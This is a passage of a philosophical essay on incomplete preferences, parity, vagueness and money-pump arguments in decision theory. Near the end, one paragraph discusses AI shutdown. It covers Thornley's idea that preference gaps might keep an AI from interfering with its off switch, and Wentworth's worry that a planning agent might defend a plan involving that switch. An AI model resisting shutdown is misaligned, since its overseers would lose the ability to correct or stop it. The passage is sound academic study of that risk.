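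The sweetening test can show that an agent has a gap, but the agent might be wrong to have it. Philosophers who argue that gaps are rational therefore often use a version of the test about which option is better, not which one the agent prefers. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. Applied to the law job A, the same job with a bonus A+ and the orchestra job B, it runs as follows:

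1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and neither is at least as good as the other.

"Better" has to mean the same thing throughout, such as better as a career for this applicant.

The conclusion is about the jobs, so a further step must connect it to the applicant's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations by the attitudes that rationality permits. A person can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent between them, or do none of these. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between x and y. If preferring x is the only permissible attitude, x is better than y.

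A defender of totality could accept the small-improvement argument and still say that having no preference is never permissible. That would leave 2³ − 1 = 7 relations, including one in which the applicant may prefer either job or be indifferent, but may not be undecided. This position is consistent, but its defender must explain why someone who may prefer either job may not also stay undecided.

### Incommensurable values and parity

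Joseph Raz, who devised the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, accepted the argument as it stands. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the current debate to his test, which counts two options as incommensurable if neither is better and something else is, or could be, better than one but not the other. On this view, it is false that one of the two jobs must be at least as good as the other, and more information or reflection would not change that.

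Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to make a comparison. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant, partly because the offer puts a price on companionship. Raz thought that people who see companionship and money as commensurable are not capable of this kind of companionship. He did not think that companionship is worth more than any sum of money, since taking the money would then always be a mistake. If Raz was right, rational people may have gaps in their preferences, and some would lose something valuable by filling them. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

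Chang agrees with Raz that A is neither better than B, worse than B nor equally good, but thinks that the jobs may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Suppose we cut the salary of the law job a dollar at a time until it is clearly worse than the orchestra job, and therefore comparable with it. Chang assumes that such a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable. If so, the jobs remain comparable as we put the dollars back one by one until we reach A. Since none of the three usual relations holds between A and B, there must be another. In her own example, Chang compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one.

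This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chang sees the resemblance and argues that it is misleading. But the premise is false for anyone whose preferences fit the earlier model with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, because a single dollar can change whether two jobs are comparable. The orchestra job is worth 0 on u₁ and 2 on u₂. Suppose the law job is worth less than 2 on u₂. If it is worth even slightly more than 0 on u₁, the jobs are incomparable. If it falls to 0 on u₁, it is worse than the orchestra job.

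Parity would not make preferences total, because when two jobs are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity matters more for whether a choice is justified. Chang thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, so on her view a choice between jobs on a par can be justified, but a choice between incomparable jobs cannot. Parity makes no difference to Nash equilibrium, which depends only on whether a player strictly prefers to deviate.

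### Vagueness

*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that there is only vagueness. Suppose we compare the orchestra job with law jobs at different salaries. The law job is better at the top of the salary range, the orchestra job is better at the bottom, and in between neither seems better. Broome thinks it is vague which of these in-between jobs is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

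In later work, Broome uses a theory of vagueness in which a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if true on every sharpening, and definitely false if false on every one. We can treat the five completions of the applicant's preferences as sharpenings of "better".

| Sharpening | A is not better than B | B is not better than A | A+ is not better than B |
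|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | true | false | true |
| A+ ∼ B ≻ A | true | false | true |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | true | false | false |
| A+ ≻ A ∼ B | true | true | false |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | false | true | false |

Two of the three statements are the halves of the first premise, and the other is the third premise. Each statement is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so none is definitely true. At least one is false in every row, so it is definitely false that all three hold together. The small-improvement argument therefore fails, even though no single premise is definitely false.

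Totality still holds on this view. Every sharpening ranks the two jobs, so it is definitely true that A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. But neither half of that statement is definitely true, so the ranking is indeterminate. On other theories of vagueness, an "or" statement with two indeterminate halves is itself indeterminate, so totality is indeterminate too. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* describes a related view, "soft incomparabilism", on which options can be incomparable, but whether they are is itself vague.

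The difference can matter in a game. In the earlier rationalizability example, the applicant could play Bottom even though every completion ruled it out. If "better" is only vague, Bottom is definitely a mistake, though it is indeterminate which strategy the applicant should have played.

#### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe is greater.

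Now suppose that, over some range of salaries, neither the law job nor the orchestra job is better and they are not equally good. The upper edge of this range would presumably be vague, so at some salaries it would be false that the orchestra job is better and vague whether the law job is. By the collapsing principle, the law job would then be better, so the edge would not be vague. The range could therefore exist only if its edges were sharp, which is hard to believe.

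Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. He says he would rather visit any large country than any country that is not large, and that size makes no other difference to him. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France must also be definitely not large.

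In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts the counterexample but calls the property contrived, and he relies more on another argument. As the salary rises through the zone, the comparison seems to shift gradually in favour of the law job. Vagueness can explain this shift, because the law job is better on more and more sharpenings. It is less clear what changes if the law job is definitely not better anywhere in the zone.

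Broome does not consider this conclusive, and we can use the model with two utility functions to answer it. The bonus widens the range of weights on u₁ that rank the law above music, even though the jobs remain incomparable. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) also models some options as incommensurable and some comparisons as vague, so we do not have to choose between the two. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, rejects the vagueness view altogether, but acknowledges that most writers on hard comparisons favour some kind of indeterminacy.

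#### Is comparability part of the word "better"?

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) defend totality for every comparative expression in natural language, not just "better". One of their principles, Strong Monotonicity, is that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Suppose we set the standard for a good career so that A+ just meets it and A just misses it. Then the orchestra job is better than A if it is good, and worse than A+ if it is not, so one of the two gaps disappears.

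*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments that use this principle. One objection to the principle is that a career can be good in more than one way. The orchestra job might be good because of the music without being better than a law job that narrowly misses the standard on pay. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", people may not know how two jobs compare, and whether rationality then requires them to have a preference is a further question.

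### Unresolved conflict and ignorance

Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) treats a gap as an unresolved conflict between the considerations that matter to a choice. As Chang describes the view, it is still admissible that A is better, that B is better or that they are equally good. The applicant can therefore decline to assert the first and third premises of the small-improvement argument. The bonus does not produce a preference, but this shows only that $1,000 does not settle how much music matters. The applicant's preferences are not total for now, but further thought may produce a ranking.

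Others think that the jobs already have a correct ranking, so totality holds, but that the applicant does not know what the ranking is. This would explain why the bonus makes no difference to the applicant's judgement. If law might be much better than music or much worse, a small improvement does little to settle which is better.

Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain every case. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not than the coffee. This person does not seem to be missing any knowledge, since they are the authority on what tastes better to them. Jeff McMahan suggested that their memory of the coffee might fade before they drink the tea. Chang answers by comparing two dresses, which a person can see side by side.

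As an example of a case where people lack this authority, Chang describes a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee seems to have positive evidence for this conclusion, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is better. Anyone who attributes the conclusion to ignorance has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

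Chang also has a version that does not depend on judgements about particular cases. It assumes that adding one dollar can never turn a law job that is worse than the orchestra into one that is better. As the salary rises from a level at which the law job is clearly worse to one at which it is clearly better, there must be a point where the job is neither better nor worse. The job also cannot be exactly as good as the orchestra at that point, because 50 cents less would then make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so one dollar would make the change that the assumption rules out. But someone who believes in a hidden ranking will reject the assumption and say that a single dollar does make the difference, at a salary nobody can identify.

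A more serious problem is that ignorance does not by itself justify a gap in preferences. Suppose the applicant thinks the law job is equally likely to be worth $20,000 more than the orchestra job or $20,000 less. On average, the two jobs are then worth the same and A+ is worth $1,000 more than B, so an applicant who goes by averages should choose A+. An applicant who still has no preference must either lack definite probabilities or reject going by averages.

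### Does having to choose require a ranking?

The main argument that rational people should have total preferences is that they have to act. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an official deciding on environmental policy, who starts without a ranking of the options and tries to reach one by reasoning. They write that well-defined preferences are "the goal, not the data". If the official never reaches a ranking, she will be unable to decide.

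They therefore give a decision maker two preference relations, one for comparisons she can justify to others and a total one for her final choices. Both use the same set of probabilities. The first follows Bewley's rule, which ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The second ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

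The earlier bet on rain has an expected utility between −0.2 and 0.2. The agent cannot justify either betting or refusing, but she has to do one of them. She refuses because the bet's lowest expected utility is below 0.

Her ranking is total, but it violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. A bet against rain on the same terms also has a lowest value of −0.2, so she is indifferent between the two bets. If a fair coin decides which bet she makes, her expected utility is 0 whether or not it rains, so she strictly prefers the coin toss to either bet. Gilboa and colleagues accept this violation because her indifference was only a default. She could keep independence by settling on one probability, such as 0.5, but the axioms do not determine which one.

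The model also assumes that the applicant can compare any two outcomes she would get for certain. It allows for gaps only in her beliefs, so it doesn't cover an applicant who knows exactly what both jobs are like and still can't compare them.

Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two ways an axiom can guide someone. It can be a general condition that their preferences should satisfy, or a rule for deriving new preferences from those they already have. Transitivity works both ways. If the official has decided that x is better than y and y is better than z, she can conclude that x is better than z. Totality works only as a general condition. It would require the applicant to compare the law with music without showing them how, so it doesn't help them reason about the two jobs.

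In reply to the argument from action, Amartya Sen holds that a justified choice requires only a maximal option, not a greatest one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The applicant has good reasons for both A+ and B and can act without ranking them.

Chang disagrees because she thinks only a positive relation between the options can make a choice objectively rational. But parity counts as such a relation, so even her view does not require total preferences. A more pressing worry, and the basis of the money-pump argument against gaps, is that a person who chooses a maximal option each time can still end up with A when A+ was available.

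### What can rationality require instead?

In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) ask what rationality requires of someone who cannot rank every pair of options. They write a ⊕ b for the option of leaving the choice between a and b until later. Their main axiom is that someone who prefers a to b and c to d must also prefer a ⊕ c to b ⊕ d, because whichever of b and d they would later choose, they could have done better by keeping a and c open instead.

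This axiom rules out cycles. Suppose that someone has the preferences a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. The first two give a ⊕ b ≻ b ⊕ c. Combining this with c ≻ a gives a ⊕ b ⊕ c ≻ b ⊕ c ⊕ a, so the person would prefer keeping three options open to keeping the same three open. But the axiom allows any number of gaps in preferences, and even someone who cannot compare any two options satisfies it.

Manzini and Mariotti also consider a stronger axiom, which says that people cannot compare two options exactly when they would rather keep both open than take either. This axiom creates a problem for an applicant who prefers each job with a bonus to the same job without one, but cannot compare jobs in different careers. Let B+ be the orchestra job with a bonus.

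- The applicant cannot compare A+ with B, so A+ ⊕ B ≻ A+.
- The applicant cannot compare B+ with A, so B+ ⊕ A ≻ B+.
- By the first axiom, the applicant prefers keeping all four jobs open to keeping only A+ and B+ open.

That is absurd, since the applicant has no use for the jobs without bonuses. Manzini and Mariotti defend the stronger axiom for preferences we infer from choices, but not for preferences as judgements, because a person may dislike leaving a decision open.

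#### Coherent extendibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists take a middle position that comes from Richard Jeffrey. On this view, a rational person's preferences may have gaps, but it must be possible to fill them without violating any other requirement of rationality. Preferences that meet this condition are called coherently extendible.

If transitivity is the only other requirement, this one is weak. A person's preferences meet it as long as no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting point. Every preorder meets it, and so do some preferences that are not transitive. For example, someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but has never compared x with z, can add a preference for x over z. People therefore do not have to work out everything that follows from their preferences, as long as they could do so without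 contradiction.

The condition is harder to meet if rationality also requires independence and continuity, so that a completion has to maximise expected utility. Suppose the applicant dislikes leaving their career to chance, and would rather have A for certain, or B for certain, than an even chance of A+ or B. These preferences contain no cycle, but no expected utility function fits them:

- If A is better than the gamble, then 2u(A) > u(A+) + u(B). Since u(A+) > u(A), it follows that u(A) > u(B).
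- If B is better than the gamble, then 2u(B) > u(A+) + u(B), so u(B) > u(A+).

B would have to be worth less than A and more than A+, although A+ is better than A. Whether this applicant is irrational depends on whether rationality requires independence, not on the gap between the two careers.

We can require coherent extendibility without holding that total preferences are better than preferences with gaps. A person's beliefs are consistent if some possible world would make them all true, but the person need not have a belief about every detail of that world. Similarly, we can use completions to check a person's existing preferences for conflicts without asking the person to adopt a completion.

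Total preferences do have a special role if people may choose only what some completion of their preferences ranks first. This rule is stricter than Sen's, which allows the applicant to take the job teaching music theory because neither the law nor the orchestra is better than teaching. The stricter rule forbids that choice because no completion that maximises expected utility ranks teaching first.

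The explanations of the gap also imply different views of completions. If the applicant is ignorant, only one completion is correct. If "better" is vague, all the completions are acceptable ways of making it precise, and if the conflict is unresolved, they are all still possible conclusions. If Raz or Chang is right, every completion contains at least one false comparison. Checking for coherent extendibility could then still reveal a conflict in the applicant's preferences, but filling the gaps would not bring the applicant closer to the truth.

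### Description, norm, idealization and convention

Whether game theorists should worry about these arguments depends on what they use the axiom for. If they use it to describe players, the relevant evidence is how people judge and choose. The experiments count against it as a universal claim, whether or not the participants were rational. Philosophical examples like the two careers count against it only if people respond to the bonus as philosophers expect.

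Aumann's objection, the small-improvement argument and Sen's account of choice together make a good case that a gap in someone's preferences is not in itself a mistake. The argument from action does not defeat this case, since people can act without a full ranking. Someone who defends totality as a norm needs to show that gaps lead to some further failure, such as an avoidable loss.

Totality may instead be an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics. If gaps in a player's preferences come from ignorance or unfinished deliberation, a player with unlimited time and information might not have any, and the axiom describes what real players would move towards as they thought harder. If the gaps come from incommensurable values, even a perfectly informed player would have them. The axiom could still be a useful approximation when those gaps are narrow, as they may be between two investment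 portfolios, but better reasoning would not make it more accurate.

Finally, a theorist may adopt totality as a convention, by treating whatever a player would choose as what the player prefers, or by filling gaps in the player's preferences to make a game easier to solve. Arguments about rationality do not refute a convention, but they limit what the theorist can conclude from it. Suppose an applicant who cannot compare the orchestra with the law job and its bonus picks the orchestra, and the theorist records this as B ≻ A+. If the orchestra then withdraws its offer and the applicant joins the law firm with the bonus, the model ranks the result as worse for the applicant, even though the applicant never judged it to be worse.

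## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be led into a sure loss?

Suppose an agent holds A+, the law job with the bonus, and someone offers to exchange it for B, the orchestra job. The agent may accept, since it does not prefer A+ to B. Someone then offers to exchange B for A, the law job without the bonus. The agent may accept again, since it does not prefer B to A. It has now lost the $1,000 bonus, which it could have kept by refusing both offers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this money pump to Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. The pump has the same structure as the tree in which backward induction gave a player A when A+ was available.

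The loss occurs only if the gap between two options remains after the bonus is added to one of them. Mandler points out that an agent can end up with something worse by swapping across gaps, but not by swapping only between options it finds equally good.

### Required swaps and permitted swaps

The best-known money pump works against cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But they prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. By charging $20 per exchange, the dean can move the candidate from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then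 back to the full professorship, $60 poorer.

A candidate who knew about all the offers in advance would avoid this. They would foresee paying to get the full professorship back, and they would rather have the assistant post than do that, so they would take the assistant post and stop. But Gustafsson shows that the dean can get around this by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to end the negotiation. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if they refuse that, the assistant post.

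The candidate would accept the assistant post if they reached that offer. At the second offer, they are therefore choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. At the first offer, they are then choosing between the associate post and a full professorship that costs $20. They prefer the full professorship, so they pay $20 for a post they could have kept for nothing.

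A candidate with cyclic preferences must either pay or act against a preference. An agent with a gap can refuse either swap without acting against any preference, so the pump is also an unreliable way to swindle the agent. If the agent stops after the first swap, the swindler has only exchanged one job for another.

Repetition can make the loss larger. Bales and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent swaps B for A, pays ten cents to turn A into A+, swaps A+ for B and starts again. (The letters follow our example.) The agent's preferences require only the payment, but it loses ten cents every round if it keeps accepting the two swaps.

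### Turning a possible loss into an argument for totality

A series of permitted choices can leave an agent worse off without showing that its preferences are irrational. Gustafsson tries to show that the preferences are irrational, and first argues that the agent should not have given up A+ for B.

1. It is irrational to end up with A when the agent knew it could keep A+ for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
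3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that remain. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer keep A+, and it has no preference between A and B, so accepting A is not irrational.
4. The mistake must therefore be giving up A+, at least if the agent goes on to accept A.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later. Giving up A+ is therefore a mistake even if the agent then keeps B.

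Gustafsson generalises this into a rule of precaution, which says that an agent should avoid a course of action if it might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. An agent that follows the rule keeps A+ from the start, so it avoids the two swaps. But Gustafsson then constructs a sequence of choices in which the same rule makes the agent pay.

Let B− be the orchestra job at slightly lower pay, and suppose that the agent cannot compare B− with A+ either. The agent holds A+ and knows that it will receive these offers in order, until it accepts one:

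| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law job with a $900 bonus | offer 2 |
| 2 | A | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | keeps A+ |

We can work backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, the agent may take B− or keep A+.
- At offer 3, refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. The agent therefore accepts B.
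- At offer 2, the agent may take A or go on and get B.
- At offer 1, refusing might lead to A, which is worse than the law job with $900, and could not lead to anything better. The agent therefore accepts.

The agent gives up $100, although it could have kept the whole bonus by refusing every offer. Unlike the two swaps, this sequence leaves the cautious agent no choice.

Gustafsson also assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. On this assumption, an agent cannot defend its preferences by pointing out that nobody is likely to make these four offers. The argument does not require the agent to have ranked every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so the argument concerns only gaps that remain after the agent has compared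 the options.

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes two readings of the example of law and music. The agent's preferences may have a gap, or they may be indeterminate. If they are indeterminate, one of the two swaps is definitely a mistake, but it is indeterminate which one. On a completion that ranks A+ above B, the first swap is a mistake. On any other completion, B ranks at least as high as A+, and so above A, which makes the second swap a mistake. If the preferences have a gap, neither swap goes against them, so the case for irrationality depends on the five steps above.

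I find the fifth step the least convincing. In a single choice between A+ and B, the agent may take B. Suppose taking B will bring a later offer of A, which the agent is certain to refuse. The agent still ends up with B, but Gustafsson's argument implies that taking B is now irrational. Gustafsson accepts this and replies that the argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. But an agent's reliable knowledge of what it will do seems highly relevant to whether it needs to take precautions.

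### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley rejects the claim that only the remaining options matter. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that gave up A+ for B refuses A. The rule also stops the cycle that Bales and colleagues describe, because B with ten cents less is worse than the B that the agent gave up at the start.

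The rule removes the agent's reason for paying in the case of the four offers. An agent that follows it will not take A after refusing a $900 bonus, or B− after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to B or A+, neither of which is worse than the law job with $900.

Thornley also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule now forbids Y because X ≻ Y. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y ≻ Z. But then X ≻ Y ≻ Z, so both options would be worse than X, and an agent that knew they were coming would not have turned down X.

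The proof does not cover surprises. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B, the orchestra unexpectedly closes, and the agent has to choose between A and unemployment. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. The rule needs an exception for such cases, so that the agent takes A. Unexpected events can also leave an agent with total preferences worse off than if it had chosen differently.

It can also be unclear what counts as turning an option down. Suppose an applicant can visit one of two recruiters. The first offers a choice between A and B, and the second a choice between A+ and B−. Gustafsson uses a problem with this structure to show that precaution is not always enough, because either visit might end in a job that is worse than one the other recruiter offers. An applicant who visits the first recruiter is never offered A+, but should still count it as an option they turned down.

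Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, deals with this by having the agent compare whole plans. The agent takes the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. In the recruiter example, the applicant can plan to get B from the first recruiter or A+ from the second, but not A or B−. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly ends up with something worse than it could have had, and extends the result to problems where chance determines some steps.

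A drawback of using memory is that two agents with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently. If both hold B and someone offers them A, an agent that started with A+ must refuse, while an agent that started with B may accept. Gustafsson objects that A+ is a sunk cost by then, so it should not affect the decision.

But the usual reason for ignoring sunk costs is that considering them leads people to choose something they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The agent who refuses A does not like B less than A. Its current preferences leave the choice open, so it can base the choice on the past without ending up with something it likes less. *Choices without preferences* (2025) also argues that gaps in people's preferences help to explain the sunk cost effect.

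### Sticking to a plan

An agent could instead decide at the start to exchange A+ for B and then keep B. Such plans are a familiar reply to money pumps, but they work better for gaps than for cycles, because an agent with a gap never has to refuse anything it prefers. The candidate negotiating with the dean, by contrast, can keep the full professorship only by planning to refuse an assistant post that they would prefer when the dean offers it.

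Gustafsson considers six accounts of how a plan could bind an agent, and most of his objections don't apply here. One account requires the agent to act against its preferences, which he considers irrational. Another has the agent change its preferences to fit the plan, but then the original preferences still look defective. A third makes the agent unable to deviate, but such a commitment would be an option that the original problem did not include.

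Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument for totality would fail if rationality required an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to do something else. He replies that abandoning a plan does not seem irrational when the agent has no preference for continuing it. Suppose the agent planned to refuse all four offers and has reached the last one. When it made the plan, it objected to B− because B was available and better. B is no longer available, so the agent seems to have no reason left to refuse B−.

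This is a fair objection to making plan-following a general requirement. It is a weaker argument that gaps are irrational, because an agent can avoid the loss by following its plans even if rationality doesn't require it to. The agent has a good reason to adopt a policy of following its plans, and its preferences never give it a reason to abandon that policy. Gustafsson would answer that a rational agent should not have to rely on a policy that it could just as rationally drop.

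The agent might also care about the history, and consider "A, having given up A+" worse than A. Its choices would then depend only on its preferences over the remaining options, because the descriptions of those options include the past. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about lost opportunities for their own sake. He also warns that if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any sequence of choices look rational.

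### Choices that look intransitive

An agent's simplest protection against a sure loss is to keep what it has unless the alternative is strictly better, as Bewley's agents do. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) shows that an agent's choices can look intransitive without exposing it to loss. The example of the three jobs illustrates how.

An agent that holds A refuses to swap it for B, and if it holds B, it refuses to swap it for A+. Yet if it holds A, it will swap it for A+. These choices look intransitive if we treat each refusal as a preference, but nobody can use them to lead the agent into a sure loss. The agent accepts a swap only if it strictly prefers what it gets, so if strict preference is transitive, it ends up with what it started with or something better.

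Behavioural economists often explain people's attachment to what they have by supposing that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as several people, which makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left that person better or worse off. If people's preferences have gaps, they can behave in the same way without their preferences ever changing. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* presents status quo bias as a way for people to protect their interests when they have no preference to guide them.

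The drawback is that the agent may miss an improvement it can reach only through an option it cannot compare with what it has. Suppose it holds A, can exchange A for B, and can then exchange B for A+. It refuses the first exchange and keeps A, although the two exchanges would have given it A+. An agent that follows Petersen's rule would not end up with A.

The following table shows where each policy can lead an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

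| Policy | Has A+, can swap it for B, then B for A | Has A+ and receives the four offers | Has A, can swap it for B, then B for A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson's precaution | A+ | law job with $900 | A+ or B |
| Keep the status quo unless something is better | A+ | A+ | A |
| Petersen's rule | A+ or B | A+ or B | A+ or B |

The problem in the last column does not arise if the agent can exchange whatever it has for the next option on a list. In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) studies a decision maker who goes through such a list and switches only to something strictly better. With transitive preferences, the final choice is always maximal. If the decision maker preferred some rejected option to the final one, they would also have preferred it to whatever they held when they rejected it. But the final choice can depend on the order of the list. The list A, B,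 A+ leads to A+, while the list B, A, A+ leads to B.

### Does avoiding loss fill the gaps?

An agent that gives up A+ for B and then refuses A behaves as if it ranked the jobs B ≻ A+ ≻ A. Someone who saw only these choices could not tell that the agent had gaps in its preferences. If every way of avoiding loss made an agent act on a completion of its preferences, gaps might be rational but would make little difference to behaviour.

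The resemblance holds only for a single run of choices, because the agent may keep A+ the next time it faces the same offers. An agent with total preferences could also vary its choice if it were indifferent between A+ and B, but we could tell the two agents apart by sweetening one of the options.

Remembering past offers can close some gaps in practice, especially when new offers come as a surprise. An agent that chose B over A+ and unexpectedly has to choose between A and B must keep B. Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the agent ranks law jobs by pay and orchestra jobs by pay, but can never compare a law job with an orchestra job. However many offers it has turned down, it can still choose either the best law job or the best orchestra job when both are available.

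AI alignment researchers have debated this question because some of them expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. They believe that any other agent would sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than an available alternative. Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about such strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent can lose money on a set of bets, restrict only its beliefs. The complete class theorem is about inferior strategies, but it assumes total preferences. Thornley also hopes to make use of preference gaps, because an AI system with no preference between being shut down earlier and later might have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Petersen's results suggest that such a system could still avoid sure losses.

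In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell reply that an agent with gaps can gain by committing to fill them. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with A or B, and can swap A for B and then B for A+. If it refuses every swap across a gap, it ends up with A half the time and B half the time. If it commits to always accepting the first swap and accepting the second with probability 1/2, it ends up with A+ half the time and B half the time. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they assume the agent looks ahead when it makes the commitment but not when it trades. An agent that also planned its trades could avoid ending up with A without committing to a ranking. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that an agent that chooses a plan is only completing its preferences at the beginning, since it then acts as if they were total and might defend a plan that involves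 its off switch. Petersen answers that the agent was free to choose another plan, but agrees that this freedom is not enough to make the agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions for that purpose.

### An opponent who designs the offers

In a game, another player may choose the offers, and that player has to consider what happens if the agent stops after the first swap. Suppose an opponent gains $1,000 if the agent exchanges A+ for B and then B for A, but loses $3,000 if the agent keeps B. Once the agent has accepted the first swap, the opponent profits on average only if the chance of the second is above 3/4. An opponent who knows that the agent follows Thornley's rule will not make the first offer.

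If an agent follows Gustafsson's precaution, the opponent can use the four offers to collect $100 without risk. The precaution is meant to protect the agent from careless choices, but it makes the agent easier to exploit when someone else knows about it and designs the sequence of offers.

The opponent may also hide the later offers. Gustafsson does not count a loss to someone who knows more as evidence of irrationality, but the agent would presumably still like to avoid it. A plan made at the start may not cover an offer that the agent did not foresee. But the agent will still refuse A if it remembers that it gave up A+, and an agent that keeps the status quo never gives up A+.

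An opponent who cannot cause the agent a loss may still be able to decide which maximal option the agent ends up with. If the agent sticks with whatever it has, an orchestra that signs it first can keep it even when a law firm offers the bonus. A law firm that signs it first has the same advantage. Neither employer has to make the agent worse off by the agent's own standards, so a rule against sure loss does not protect the agent from this kind of influence.

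Another player can profit from a money pump without setting out to run one. Suppose an applicant leaves A+ for the orchestra, and the law firm then tries to hire them back. The two are now in the earlier game in which the firm decides whether to offer the bonus, and which equilibrium they reach depends on whether the applicant takes past choices into account. If the applicant would accept A, the firm offers A and saves $1,000. If the applicant remembers turning down A+ and would refuse anything less, the firm has to offer the bonus again. To predict the firm's offer, a theorist needs to know both the applicant's preferences and how the applicant chooses between options those preferences don't rank.
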